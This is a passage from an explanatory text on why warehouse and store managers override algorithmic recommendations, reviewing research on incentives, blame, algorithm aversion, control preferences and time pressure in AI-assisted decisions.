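People's goals can differ even when nobody is protecting a department's interests. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied how managers at the clothing chain Zara responded to price recommendations from a decision-support system. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that the managers' pattern of following the recommendations was consistent with their paying more attention to stock and sales than to revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left at the end of winter. It would sell 70 at €60, for €4,200, or 95 at €40, for €3,800. A manager who walks past the coats every day may choose €40 because it nearly clears the rack,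 even though it brings in less revenue. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca therefore tried two interventions to draw managers' attention to revenue.

The remedy for the packing manager is probably to change how the company measures her. If it rewards her for packing's output and counts her refusals against her, she can't satisfy both demands. It could instead judge all the managers on a shift by how many parcels leave the building on time, which would give her a reason to release people when another area needs them more.

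Sometimes the tool's goal needs changing. If a manager keeps a worker with a sore back away from heavy parcels, hourly output may fall, and a company that scores overrides only by parcels handled would count this as a mistake. Before scoring overrides, the company has to decide which results matter and whether any limits, such as rest breaks, should never be traded for output.

### Effort

Proposing a move takes the software very little computation, but the manager may have to walk across the building, choose three people and explain why they are moving again. A program that recalculates staffing every three minutes does so 160 times in an eight-hour shift. If every recalculation produced a proposal and she spent three minutes on each, she would have no time for anything else. She has to ignore some proposals, and those that take the most work to carry out are the easiest to ignore.

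Other workers depart from a recommended plan to save themselves effort. In a 2018 study, Ibanez and colleagues found that doctors reordered their tasks to group similar ones together. This spares them the mental effort of switching but may lower their productivity in the long run. In 2022, Sun and colleagues suggested that workers in Alibaba's warehouses may also have been saving effort when they packed orders in larger boxes than the software recommended.

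If effort is the cause, managers refuse more often when a proposal is harder to carry out, even if the expected benefit is the same. The analyst can test this by comparing moves to the next station with moves to the far end of the building that have the same predicted gain. Managers who refuse 20% of the near moves and 50% of the far ones may be avoiding the walk. But the analyst should first check that the tool has subtracted walking time from the predicted gain. If it hasn't, the far moves are worth less than they appear, and the managers may be right to refuse them.

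What managers do instead of following a recommendation also helps explain why they didn't follow it. A manager with a better plan often makes a different move, while one who is short of time usually leaves everybody where they are. The log may also contain many late acceptances from the manager who is short of time, because she saves up several proposals for one trip across the floor. Ordering her to comply more often won't give her more time, but the company could send fewer proposals by dropping those whose gain is too small to justify the interruption.

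### Blame that falls on the person

Companies that tell managers to trust the software usually still hold them responsible for what happens on the shift. Shopifreaks cites this combination as a reason for the resistance at Amazon, and adds that managers have little incentive to favour an algorithm that may eventually take their jobs. Neither point is evidence of what the managers were thinking, but being held responsible can change which risks a sensible person accepts.

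Suppose the tool recommends moving a packer to sorting for an hour, where his work would be worth $25. If packing misses a lorry because he is gone, the company loses $500, so it should keep him in packing only if the chance of that is greater than 25/500, or 5%. The manager may keep him there even if the chance is only 1%, because nobody will criticise her for a slightly slow hour in sorting, whereas her boss will want to know why the lorry left without its parcels.

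At a 2% chance, 100 such overrides would cost the company $2,500 in lost work and save it $1,000 in missed lorries. Each one would still sound like reasonable caution if she had to justify it. An analyst can detect the problem only by counting how often, across all the overrides, packing actually needed the extra person.

The store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* tended to inflate the recommended quantity when they placed an order. This would make sense if customers and bosses notice an empty shelf sooner than surplus stock in the back room. But the managers also postponed recommended orders, which makes empty shelves more likely, so fear of being blamed for them can explain only part of the managers' behaviour.

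Managers who override recommendations out of fear of blame tend to choose the option whose failure would attract less attention, and they override more or less often as the consequences for them change. Overrides may jump in the week after a colleague gets into trouble over a missed lorry, even if volumes and forecast quality have not changed. They may fall when head office announces that it will take responsibility for the results of any recommendation a manager follows in good faith. The analyst needs the dates of such events alongside the log.

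Blame can also discourage overrides that the company needs. If head office questions every refusal and never questions an acceptance, a manager is safest accepting advice she knows is wrong. Amazon's plan to track each departure and count fewer interventions as success could have this effect. By that measure, Manager A in the earlier example, who accepted everything, would look better than Manager C, who rejected only wrong advice. The catch rate would fall along with the number of overrides.

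An operator's wish to avoid effort or blame is easy to mistake for algorithm aversion, because in each case the operator refuses advice that would have helped the company. The company needs more than a count of refusals to tell these motives apart.

### Keeping and using an override log

The log should cover every recommendation, including those that managers accept, because the analyst can't calculate a refusal rate from refusals alone. An entry might look like this:

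| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The recommendation and its predicted gain | Move three people from packing to sorting; 40 more parcels on time |
| The software version | Release 14 |
| Conditions at the time | Staff and parcels at each station; lorries due |
| When the tool issued it and when the manager responded | 18:06 and 18:09 |
| What the manager did | Moved one person |
| Her reason | Missing fact: the other two are trainees who can't sort yet |
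| The result | Parcels that left the building on time over the next two hours |

Describing an override as "moved one person" is more useful than describing it as "overridden", because the size and direction of a change can matter. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a 2009 study of demand forecasting in which Fildes and colleagues found that the effect of human adjustments on accuracy varied with their size and direction, and with the company.

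The manager should give her reason when she decides, before she knows how the evening went. A short list of reasons with room for a comment is enough, since a long form would make refusing more work and encourage her to accept bad advice. Few people will select "too much trouble" or "I would get the blame", so the analyst has to infer those causes from patterns across many entries. A stated reason may also be wrong, so the analyst should check an entry such as "lorry delayed" against the dock records.

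Next, the analyst scores the overrides by their results, using the lottery described earlier, which randomly reverses one in twenty low-risk overrides. One building may produce too few tests, so a company could pool several buildings. Suppose ten buildings record 4,000 low-risk overrides in a quarter and test 200 of them. The last column of the table compares on-time parcels when the override stood with on-time parcels when the lottery reversed it.

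| Reason given | Overrides | Tested by lottery | Effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry delayed | 800 | 40 | +6% |
| Lull will end soon | 1,200 | 60 | +3% |
| My area needs the people | 1,600 | 80 | −4% |
| None | 400 | 20 | −1% |

Half of these overrides help and half do harm, so the average gain in output of 0.4% understates how much individual overrides matter. The −1% comes from only 20 tests and could easily be chance. Even the results for the larger groups need a margin of error before anyone acts on them.

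The value of overrides may also vary from person to person. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override a predictive algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the remaining 10% did better, a difference that an average across all the judges would hide. The more successful judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have.

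A company that wants to find out which of its managers are best at overriding the system needs many tests per person. A manager who overrides at random, with an even chance of being right each time, will be right in at least 14 of 20 tests about 6% of the time. Among 50 such managers, about three would look talented through luck. A safer method is to identify promising managers in one quarter, then check whether their overrides still do better in the next. If so, the analyst should ask those managers what they look at before they reject a recommendation.

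The company can then use what it has learned to improve the tool. In the example, it would connect the tool to the dock schedule so that a delayed lorry changes the forecast. It would also stop the tool from proposing a move unless the expected lull is more than twice the walking time. It shouldn't simply train the tool to imitate past overrides, because 40% of those in the table came from managers who wanted to keep people in their own areas, and the tool would learn to do the same. For those overrides, the company should look first at how it measures the managers.

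Each change also tests the explanation behind it. If delayed lorries were the real reason for 800 refusals, most of those refusals should disappear once the tool has the dock schedule. If managers keep refusing just as often and give a different reason, the analyst has misread the cause.

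## When overrides come from distrust or the wish to keep control

Suppose the company has dealt with every cause of refusal discussed so far. It has connected the tool to the dock schedule, subtracted walking time, judged all managers by how many parcels leave on time, and promised not to blame anyone who follows the advice. If the packing manager still refuses a third of the proposals, and the lottery shows that her refusals do harm, she may distrust the tool or want to keep the decision for herself.

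Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the alternative. The main experiments on it, from 2015 to 2025, used statistical models, simple calculations and a self-learning pricing program, so they are only indirect evidence about language-model advisers.

### Losing faith after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three, people in a university laboratory used admissions data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, people online predicted how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. That person was usually the participant.

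In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to see the model's past results, the person's, both or neither before betting. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about air passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In three of the four experiments, this was true even of those who had seen it beat the person. In the fourth, the difference could have been due to chance.

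Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it could rank only about six. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 right and getting about two. Across the experiments, however, participants reliably lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but did not reliably lose confidence in a person after seeing that person's larger errors.

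Doubts about a model's accuracy don't fully explain why people reject it. In the largest experiment, some participants believed that the model would be exactly right more often than they would. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they hadn't seen its results, but only 55% did if they had. The rest bet on themselves, even though they expected to be exactly right less often.

A shift manager can use Bayes' rule to work out how far one mistake should lower her trust. Suppose she thinks the tool is equally likely to be good (right nine times in ten) or poor (right six times in ten). One wrong recommendation multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.1/0.4, which lowers the probability from 50% to 20%. Each right one multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6. After nine right recommendations and one wrong one, she should be about 91% sure that the tool is good. If she remembers the evening when packing ran short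 but forgets the nine when nothing went wrong, her estimate will stay at 20%.

An analyst can look for signs of distrust in the override log. If the tool misjudges a public holiday and the manager then refuses more of its holiday proposals, she has learned that it is weak on holidays. If she also refuses more proposals on ordinary Tuesdays, where its accuracy hasn't changed, the holiday error has probably made her distrust it more generally.

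### A small right to adjust

A later study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts a little. Some participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and relying entirely on their own. Others had the same choice, but could adjust each of the model's forecasts within a limit if they chose the model.

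*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a machine-learning model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The table shows how many people chose the model. The first three rows come from an early manuscript of the 2018 paper.

| Task | Participants in the experiment | Chose the model if they couldn't change it | Chose it if they could adjust it |
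|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' test scores, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
| Air passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) |
| Pupils' test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) |
| Bicycle rentals, online | 280 | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bicycles) |

The most surprising result, in the third row, is that cutting the permitted adjustment from ten percentiles to two made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. People allowed to adjust by ten percentiles moved the forecasts by only five on average, and those allowed two moved them by 1.3. People who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors than people who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

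The kind of freedom participants had mattered more than the amount. Some could replace any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with any number they liked. About as many people chose to use the model under this rule, but in the air-passenger task they did no better than those who couldn't change anything, partly because they made large changes. A company that gave each manager ten free refusals a week would be using this less successful rule.

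The shift manager already has more freedom than any of these participants, since she can ignore the tool altogether. The results therefore matter most to a company that wants to make its recommendations binding, as Amazon's planners did. Managers might accept a binding plan more readily if they could add or remove one person from each move, although nobody has reported testing this in a warehouse.

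Bohlen and colleagues also showed half of their participants charts of how the model worked, such as how temperature affected its forecasts. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations might still help, since participants saw the charts before they knew they would have to choose, and detecting an effect on accuracy as small as the one observed would have taken about 1,300 people. How a system displays its reasons may also matter. But the experiment gives a company little reason to expect that explaining the tool once will do as much as letting managers adjust it.

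### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then guess again after receiving advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below the true weight. Some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were accurate, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

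Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from "an algorithm" and 30% when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds would have moved to about 150 with the algorithm's advice and 147 with other people's. Lay people also preferred the algorithm when they forecast how popular songs would be and whom a stranger would find attractive. Researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the outcome expected participants to rely less on the algorithm than on people.

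These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues because the studies compared the algorithm with different alternatives. In the weight experiment, the alternative was advice from strangers. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Even a weight of 0.45 on the algorithm's advice means people moved less than halfway towards an almost perfect answer.

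Seeing a model make mistakes can also put people off using it. In the 2015 experiments, participants who hadn't seen the model's results chose it more often than they chose the person, so the aversion appeared only with experience. However, Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it err.

Professionals who make forecasts regularly gave less weight to the algorithm than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. The type of task can matter too. In older studies, people preferred their friends' recommendations to a computer's for books, films and jokes. Staffing is less a matter of taste, which should favour the algorithm, but the shift manager knows the job, sees the tool's mistakes every week and compares its plan with her own. She is therefore more prone to algorithm aversion than most participants in these experiments.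 A manager in her first week may instead rely on the tool too much.

Later work supports this mixed picture. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) reviews the literature and concludes that attitudes vary widely between people and situations, that people lose trust in algorithms quickly after errors, and that experts are often more averse to them. *In Praise of Computation* offered people a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, and they divided about equally. Some moved towards the algorithm when they learned more about it, but many didn't. In *Worse Than Human?* (2022), consumers often preferred to let an algorithm decide, and what each option would cost or gain them affected their choice more than its accuracy did.

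### The Alibaba picking experiment

A field experiment in one of Alibaba's Chinese warehouses shows that workers' reactions to an algorithm depend heavily on whom it replaces. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) studied pickers, who collect ordered goods from the shelves. For 15 days, half of the pickers received their lists of items from a person, and the other half scanned a bar code and received theirs from a machine. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, so the groups differed only in whether a person or a machine appeared to assign the work.

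Workers who believed that an algorithm assigned their lists rated the process about one standard deviation fairer and picked 15.6–17.9% more efficiently. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second field experiment with other workers gave similar results. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness. The main experiment covered nearly 4,500 lists but only 50 workers, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

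The pickers were going to be told what to collect by either a person or a machine, and they preferred a machine because it couldn't have favourites. The shift manager, who can accept or reject the tool's advice, stands to lose a decision she now makes herself. The same tool could therefore annoy her and please the packers, who may find it fairer to be assigned to sorting by a program than by her.

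### Trust against self-confidence

A manager may keep to her own plan without distrusting the tool. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public failed to follow correct algorithmic advice in 45.1% of cases, and participants from West Point, the US military academy, in 44.4%. The study counts these cases as algorithm aversion but acknowledges that some people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

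In a 1994 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee and Moray found that trust and self-confidence work together. Operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted their own ability to run the plant by hand, and manual control when the opposite was true. They also had individual leanings towards one or the other. As a rough rule, an operator follows the system when

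trust − self-confidence > b,

where b is her personal preference for doing the work herself. If b is zero, she follows whichever she trusts more. In the experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, most people who were equally confident in the model and the person bet on the person, which suggests that b is usually positive.

The rule implies that refusals can rise even when trust in the tool hasn't changed. In one of the 2015 experiments, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the others had. They were about as confident in the model as the other participants were (2.8 against 2.7 on a five-point scale) but more confident in themselves (3.2 against 2.7), and fewer of them chose the model. Higher self-confidence may also be why the shop managers in the earlier example overrode their reordering software most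 when it was most precise.

For the warehouse, improving the tool may not be enough. The company could also show the manager how her own plans turned out, next to the tool's. But it shouldn't expect too much from the comparison, because of the participants in 2015 who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model win, and many still bet on the person.

### Advice or full delegation in a pricing game

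*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) directly compared advice with full delegation. Its 300 laboratory participants played sellers in a two-firm market. Each round, both firms set a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were equal. No customer would pay more than 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120, but if one cut its price to 3, it took all the customers and earned 180.

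The algorithm had learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms. It charged 4 until the rival charged something else, then dropped to 1 until both firms had charged 1, and then returned to 4. A firm that undercut it earned 210 over two rounds (180, then 30), less than the 240 it would have earned by staying at 4.

Participants played five games, each with many rounds, in one of three treatments with 100 people each. In the first, they set all prices themselves. In the second, they decided at the start of each game whether to let the algorithm set every price in it. In the third, they decided whether to receive its recommendations, which they could override in any round. All participants had practised against the algorithm, and those who could adopt it had also seen figures on its past performance.

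Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the treatment and the game. On average, about 53% adopted it when that meant delegating fully, and about 82% when they could override its recommendations. Adoption fell as participants gained experience, by roughly five percentage points per game with full delegation and two with recommendations.

The right to override therefore attracted more users, as it had in the forecasting experiments. But it also removed much of the benefit, as the average profits per round show.

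| | Both firms used the algorithm | Only one used it | Neither used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 120 each | User 57, rival 95 | 50 each |
| Recommendations | 69 each | User 61, rival 61 | 70 each |

When the algorithm recommended a price of 4, participants followed it 50–79% of the time, depending on the game. When it recommended 1, they charged more in 32–43% of cases, which prolonged the periods of low prices. Normann and colleagues suggest that people accepted the algorithm in principle but rejected particular recommendations that looked costly. A company that counted only how many managers had switched a tool on would miss these rejections.

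For some people, giving up the algorithm may have been a reasonable reaction to how their rivals played. In about a third of the games in which only one firm had delegated, the other player repeatedly undercut the algorithm and then accepted the low price in the next round. The firms that had delegated earned an average of 21 a round against such players, compared with 90 against others.

All of this limits what the experiment can show about staffing. The algorithm's job was to keep prices high, and its value depended on how a competitor responded. Parcel volumes don't respond to a staffing plan the way a competitor responds to a price. The closest parallel in a warehouse would be a packing manager who releases packers whenever the tool recommends it, sees that the sorting manager never releases anyone, and stops cooperating. The experiment suggests that a company should look for this pattern,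 but it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

### Paying to keep a decision

People sometimes give up money to keep control of a decision. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. The average participant gave up 8–15% of expected earnings to stay in control, based on how likely participants thought each answer was to be right. The partner was a person, so the result may not apply to software.

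Some players in the pricing game made a different kind of sacrifice. A player who kept undercutting the algorithm could expect to earn 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, while the rival averaged 15. Both would have earned 120 a round if they had charged 4 throughout. The players who undercut gave up 15 a round but finished far ahead of the rival. Normann and colleagues think these players wanted to win, which is a different motive from wanting control.

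In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a game with an AI partner and earned a bonus for each dish they delivered together. Most chose a partner whose behaviour they could adjust rather than one with fixed or hidden settings. They may have valued control for its own sake, but they also judged the adjustable partner more effective. But some people in the survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) said they would pay for a service that automated tasks for them. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to say so, although trust didn't predict how much they would pay.

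### Is such a refusal an error?

A manager who rejects better advice without a reason is making a mistake if only parcels matter, but one defence of her is that control has value in itself. Participants in the 2018 study who could adjust the model were happier with how they made forecasts and more tolerant of errors. If a manager would give up $10 a shift to run her own area, and her refusals cost $6 a shift, stopping them would do more harm than good.

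Another defence is that refusing protects the warehouse from faults that nobody has found yet. The strength of this argument depends on how she refuses. Suppose that following a sound recommendation gains $10, that a hidden fault makes a recommendation cost $1,000, and that this happens with probability q. If she refuses a share r of recommendations at random, her average result per recommendation is

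(1 − r) × [(1 − q) × $10 − q × $1,000].

If q is below about 1%, the bracket is positive and every random refusal loses money on average. If q is higher, she should refuse everything until somebody fixes the tool. Refusing one recommendation in five at random, as Manager B did, is never the best choice. To protect the warehouse, the shift manager has to look at the recommendations and pick out the doubtful ones.

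She can do that even with a good tool. In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants predicted better than the model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its forecasts. Some were probably lucky, but the result suggests that people can improve on a model when they start from its answer. Planning some shifts herself may also keep the manager in practice for when the system fails.

The main objection to valuing control for its own sake is that other people bear the consequences. Participants in the forecasting experiments lost their own bonuses when they refused the model, but if the shift manager refuses a recommendation, customers wait for their parcels and the sorters work through a backlog, while her pay stays the same. Her $10 worth of satisfaction can't justify $200 of harm to them. The packers might also like some control over where they work, and her right to decide gives them none.

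A refusal can also benefit people other than the one who refuses. In the last pricing game, overrides reduced both what sellers earned and what buyers paid. Customers paid about 3.1 on average when people set all the prices, 2.7 when firms could delegate fully and 2.2 when firms could override recommendations.

The warehouse manager may be able to keep some control without much harm to anyone. The tool could set the number of people to move while she chooses which three packers go and whether they finish the pallet they are working on first. If she refuses less often once she has those choices, she probably wanted a say in the decision more than she doubted the forecast.

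## Human judgement when there are seconds or minutes to decide

A manager can pick out doubtful recommendations only if she has time to look at each one. If the warehouse tool proposes six moves every three minutes, she has 30 seconds for each, provided she does nothing else. Over a ten-hour shift, she would have to review 1,200 proposals.

If her other work leaves her two hours for the tool, a fifth of her shift, she has six seconds per proposal, about enough to read it. A proper check, in which she looks at the packing line and finds out when the next lorry is due, might take two minutes. She can make 60 of those, covering 5% of the proposals. If 240 of the 1,200 are wrong and she picks at random which to check, she will examine about 12 of the wrong ones. Even if she recognises all 12, accepting the rest unread means she catches only 5% of the wrong proposals.

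Carrying out a move takes longer than judging it. If the operator needs three minutes to arrange each move, a batch of six takes her 18 minutes, during which the tool issues 36 more proposals. She will leave most proposals unanswered, whatever she thinks of them. Her answers to the rest depend on how well she can judge in a few seconds.

### What an experienced person can judge at a glance

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders decide what to do at a burning building. Most commanders described considering only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two when under pressure (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1986, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*). Klein proposed that experienced commanders recognise a fire as a familiar kind, and so know what to watch, what should happen next and what action usually works. They imagine carrying out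 that action in the building in front of them, adjust the plan if they foresee a problem, and look for another only if they can't make the first one work.

A shift manager may work in the same way. She sees half-full carts at the end of the packing line ten minutes before a lorry leaves, knows what usually follows, and keeps her packers where they are. She can decide in six seconds because she does not compare options, but she will make the wrong decision just as quickly if this evening only looks like the ones she remembers.

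Klein emphasised the successes of intuition, while Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting its errors. They worked out where they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), which sets two conditions for trusting a quick judgement. The environment must be regular enough that visible signs reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound, because people can be just as confident when neither condition holds.

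A warehouse meets the conditions for some judgements and not for others.

| What the manager has to judge | Do visible signs predict it? | Does she soon learn whether she was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Is sorting about to back up? | Yes, she can see the queue growing | Yes, within minutes |
| Will this lull in packing be short? | Partly, if she can see the dock | Yes, within minutes |
| How many orders will arrive in the next two hours? | Hardly, because customers place them out of her sight | Yes, but hours later |
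| Would the move she refused have helped? | Partly | No |

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some parts of a job and not others. The manager's quick "no" deserves weight when she senses that packing is about to fall behind. It deserves much less when she thinks the two-hour forecast looks too high, unless she knows something about tonight's orders that isn't in the tool's data.

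People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and seemed to confirm his predictions. Similarly, a manager who always keeps spare packers, and always sees them busy, may conclude that they were needed, although people tend to stretch their work to fill the time they have.

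Both conditions can lapse without anyone noticing. A new conveyor changes how a queue looks before it backs up, so last year's experience may mislead her until she has relearned the signs. Her skill also depends on seeing the floor. If she answers proposals from a desk, the screen may show none of the signs she has learned to recognise.

### Advice before or after the operator's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how time pressure affects people who receive advice. Members of the public played doctors who had to choose medicines for sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The researchers simulated the adviser and controlled its accuracy. The adviser recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A second-best answer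 earned half a point, so the adviser's score was 70%.

In the main experiment, 316 people each had 20 minutes to work on puzzles. Some saw no timer. Others saw two, one for the whole session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle, though they could go over the 60 seconds. Some people saw the advice along with each puzzle, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without timers, then with them.

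| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Gave the adviser's answer when it was wrong or second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | n/a |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the advice first, time pressure made them much more likely to repeat the adviser's mistakes. Yet their scores barely fell, while people without advice lost 15 points. Relying more on the adviser under time pressure was reasonable, since the adviser scored 70% and a rushed person working alone scored 51%. The danger is that operators catch fewer errors when they most need the advice.

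Asking rushed people to answer before seeing advice reduced their reliance on bad advice, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle and did not clearly improve their average score. It may have helped some people more than others. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split participants into those who relied on bad advice more and those who relied on it less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who relied on it more scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. The others did about equally well both ways. Participants' behaviour in the first ten minutes also predicted which group they would be in for the next ten.

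An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off every five minutes. It found no clear increase in reliance on bad advice while the timers were on, apparently because people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was turned off. If managers do the same, those who accept proposals without reading them during the December rush could keep doing so in January, even when they have more time.

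### Pathologists with ten seconds

Unlike studies that use logic puzzles, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested people on a task where they could use years of experience. The 28 participants all worked professionally with tissue samples, and most were pathologists with at least 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later they did so again, this time with an image-recognition model's estimate beside each image. In both rounds they rated half the images against a ten-second timer, and each of those images blurred after 7.5 seconds.

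The study measured reliance as

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|),

where "first" is the expert's estimate from the earlier round. The result is 0 if she ignores the advice, 1 if she adopts it and 0.5 if she ends up halfway. Average reliance was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it, a difference too large to put down to chance. In practical terms it is modest. An expert who first said 40% and saw the model say 60% would end at about 50% without the timer and 51% with it.

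Time pressure also weakened a different bias, the experts' tendency to give more weight to the model when it agreed with their own earlier mistake. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts accept the model's estimate more readily whether or not it matches their own view.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) later used the same data to examine how this affected the diagnoses. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right unaided gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The timer did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The model's advice still improved the experts' overall performance and offset part of the harm the timer did to their unaided estimates. Experts who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the advice less.

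The study gave pathologists ten seconds for each image, whereas their usual time pressure comes from the number of samples waiting. It is still useful evidence that expertise reduces the influence of advice under time pressure but does not remove it.

### Time pressure compared with money at stake

Companies sometimes hope that holding people accountable for errors will keep them alert. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, separated the effects of a deadline and money. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. Participants gave an answer, saw a statistical classifier's prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

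Every participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. In one, each correct answer earned 50 cents. In another, each wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the last, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds. A third of the participants saw the AI's verdict alone, a third also saw the words that had influenced it, and the rest read an explanation written by ChatGPT.

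The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The deadline lowered accuracy slightly. Under the deadline, people who saw explanations were less likely to switch to the classifier's answer when the classifier was right, and less likely to keep their own answer when it was wrong. Time pressure had made them worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than too trusting of it.

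They also hurried more than they had to. They took about 20 seconds on average when allowed 30, compared with about 30 when there was no limit. A countdown on the manager's screen might similarly lead the manager to decide sooner than the deadline requires.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that pressure to perform makes people more vigilant. Participants with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, although the difference was not conclusive. Those who took longer over a decision rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. The manager therefore can't count on extra seconds to improve her decisions unless she uses them to find out something new.

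### Why the findings conflict

Rosbach and colleagues point out that the evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation is mixed. They cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. Some researchers still treat the link as settled. To validate a new measure of reliance, *Offloading Score* (2026) gave 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, on the assumption that a valid measure should be higher for the group with less time.

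Part of the conflict may come from whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed an AI prediction at the start of each task, and people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's advice after people had already decided, and people with more time were more willing to accept it. In both experiments, having less time seems to have kept people close to their starting point, whether that was the AI's prediction or their own decision.

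This would explain how one manager can accept too many proposals on one evening and refuse too many on another. Haste makes her stay with the proposal if it reaches her before she has looked at the floor, and with her own plan if she has already settled on one. The pathologists fit this account, because they saw the model's estimate along with the image and had given their own estimates weeks before. The hotel reviews fit only in part. The deadline made people less inclined to take good advice that came second, as the account predicts, but it also made them more inclined to abandon correct answers of their own.

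Mastrianni and colleagues also tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians on 12 simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The AI was again simulated and was occasionally wrong. Clinicians made more correct decisions with a display that organised the patient's information and recommended a treatment than with no help. A display that only organised the information brought no clear improvement, though the experiment also found no clear difference between the two displays. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

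The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, so many clinicians had already formed a view and used the recommendation as a check. A warehouse could copy that order without adding a step by showing the manager the queues and lorry times shortly before the proposed move. Some clinicians valued the check, but others thought the advice lacked nuance or might bias them.

### When customers are waiting

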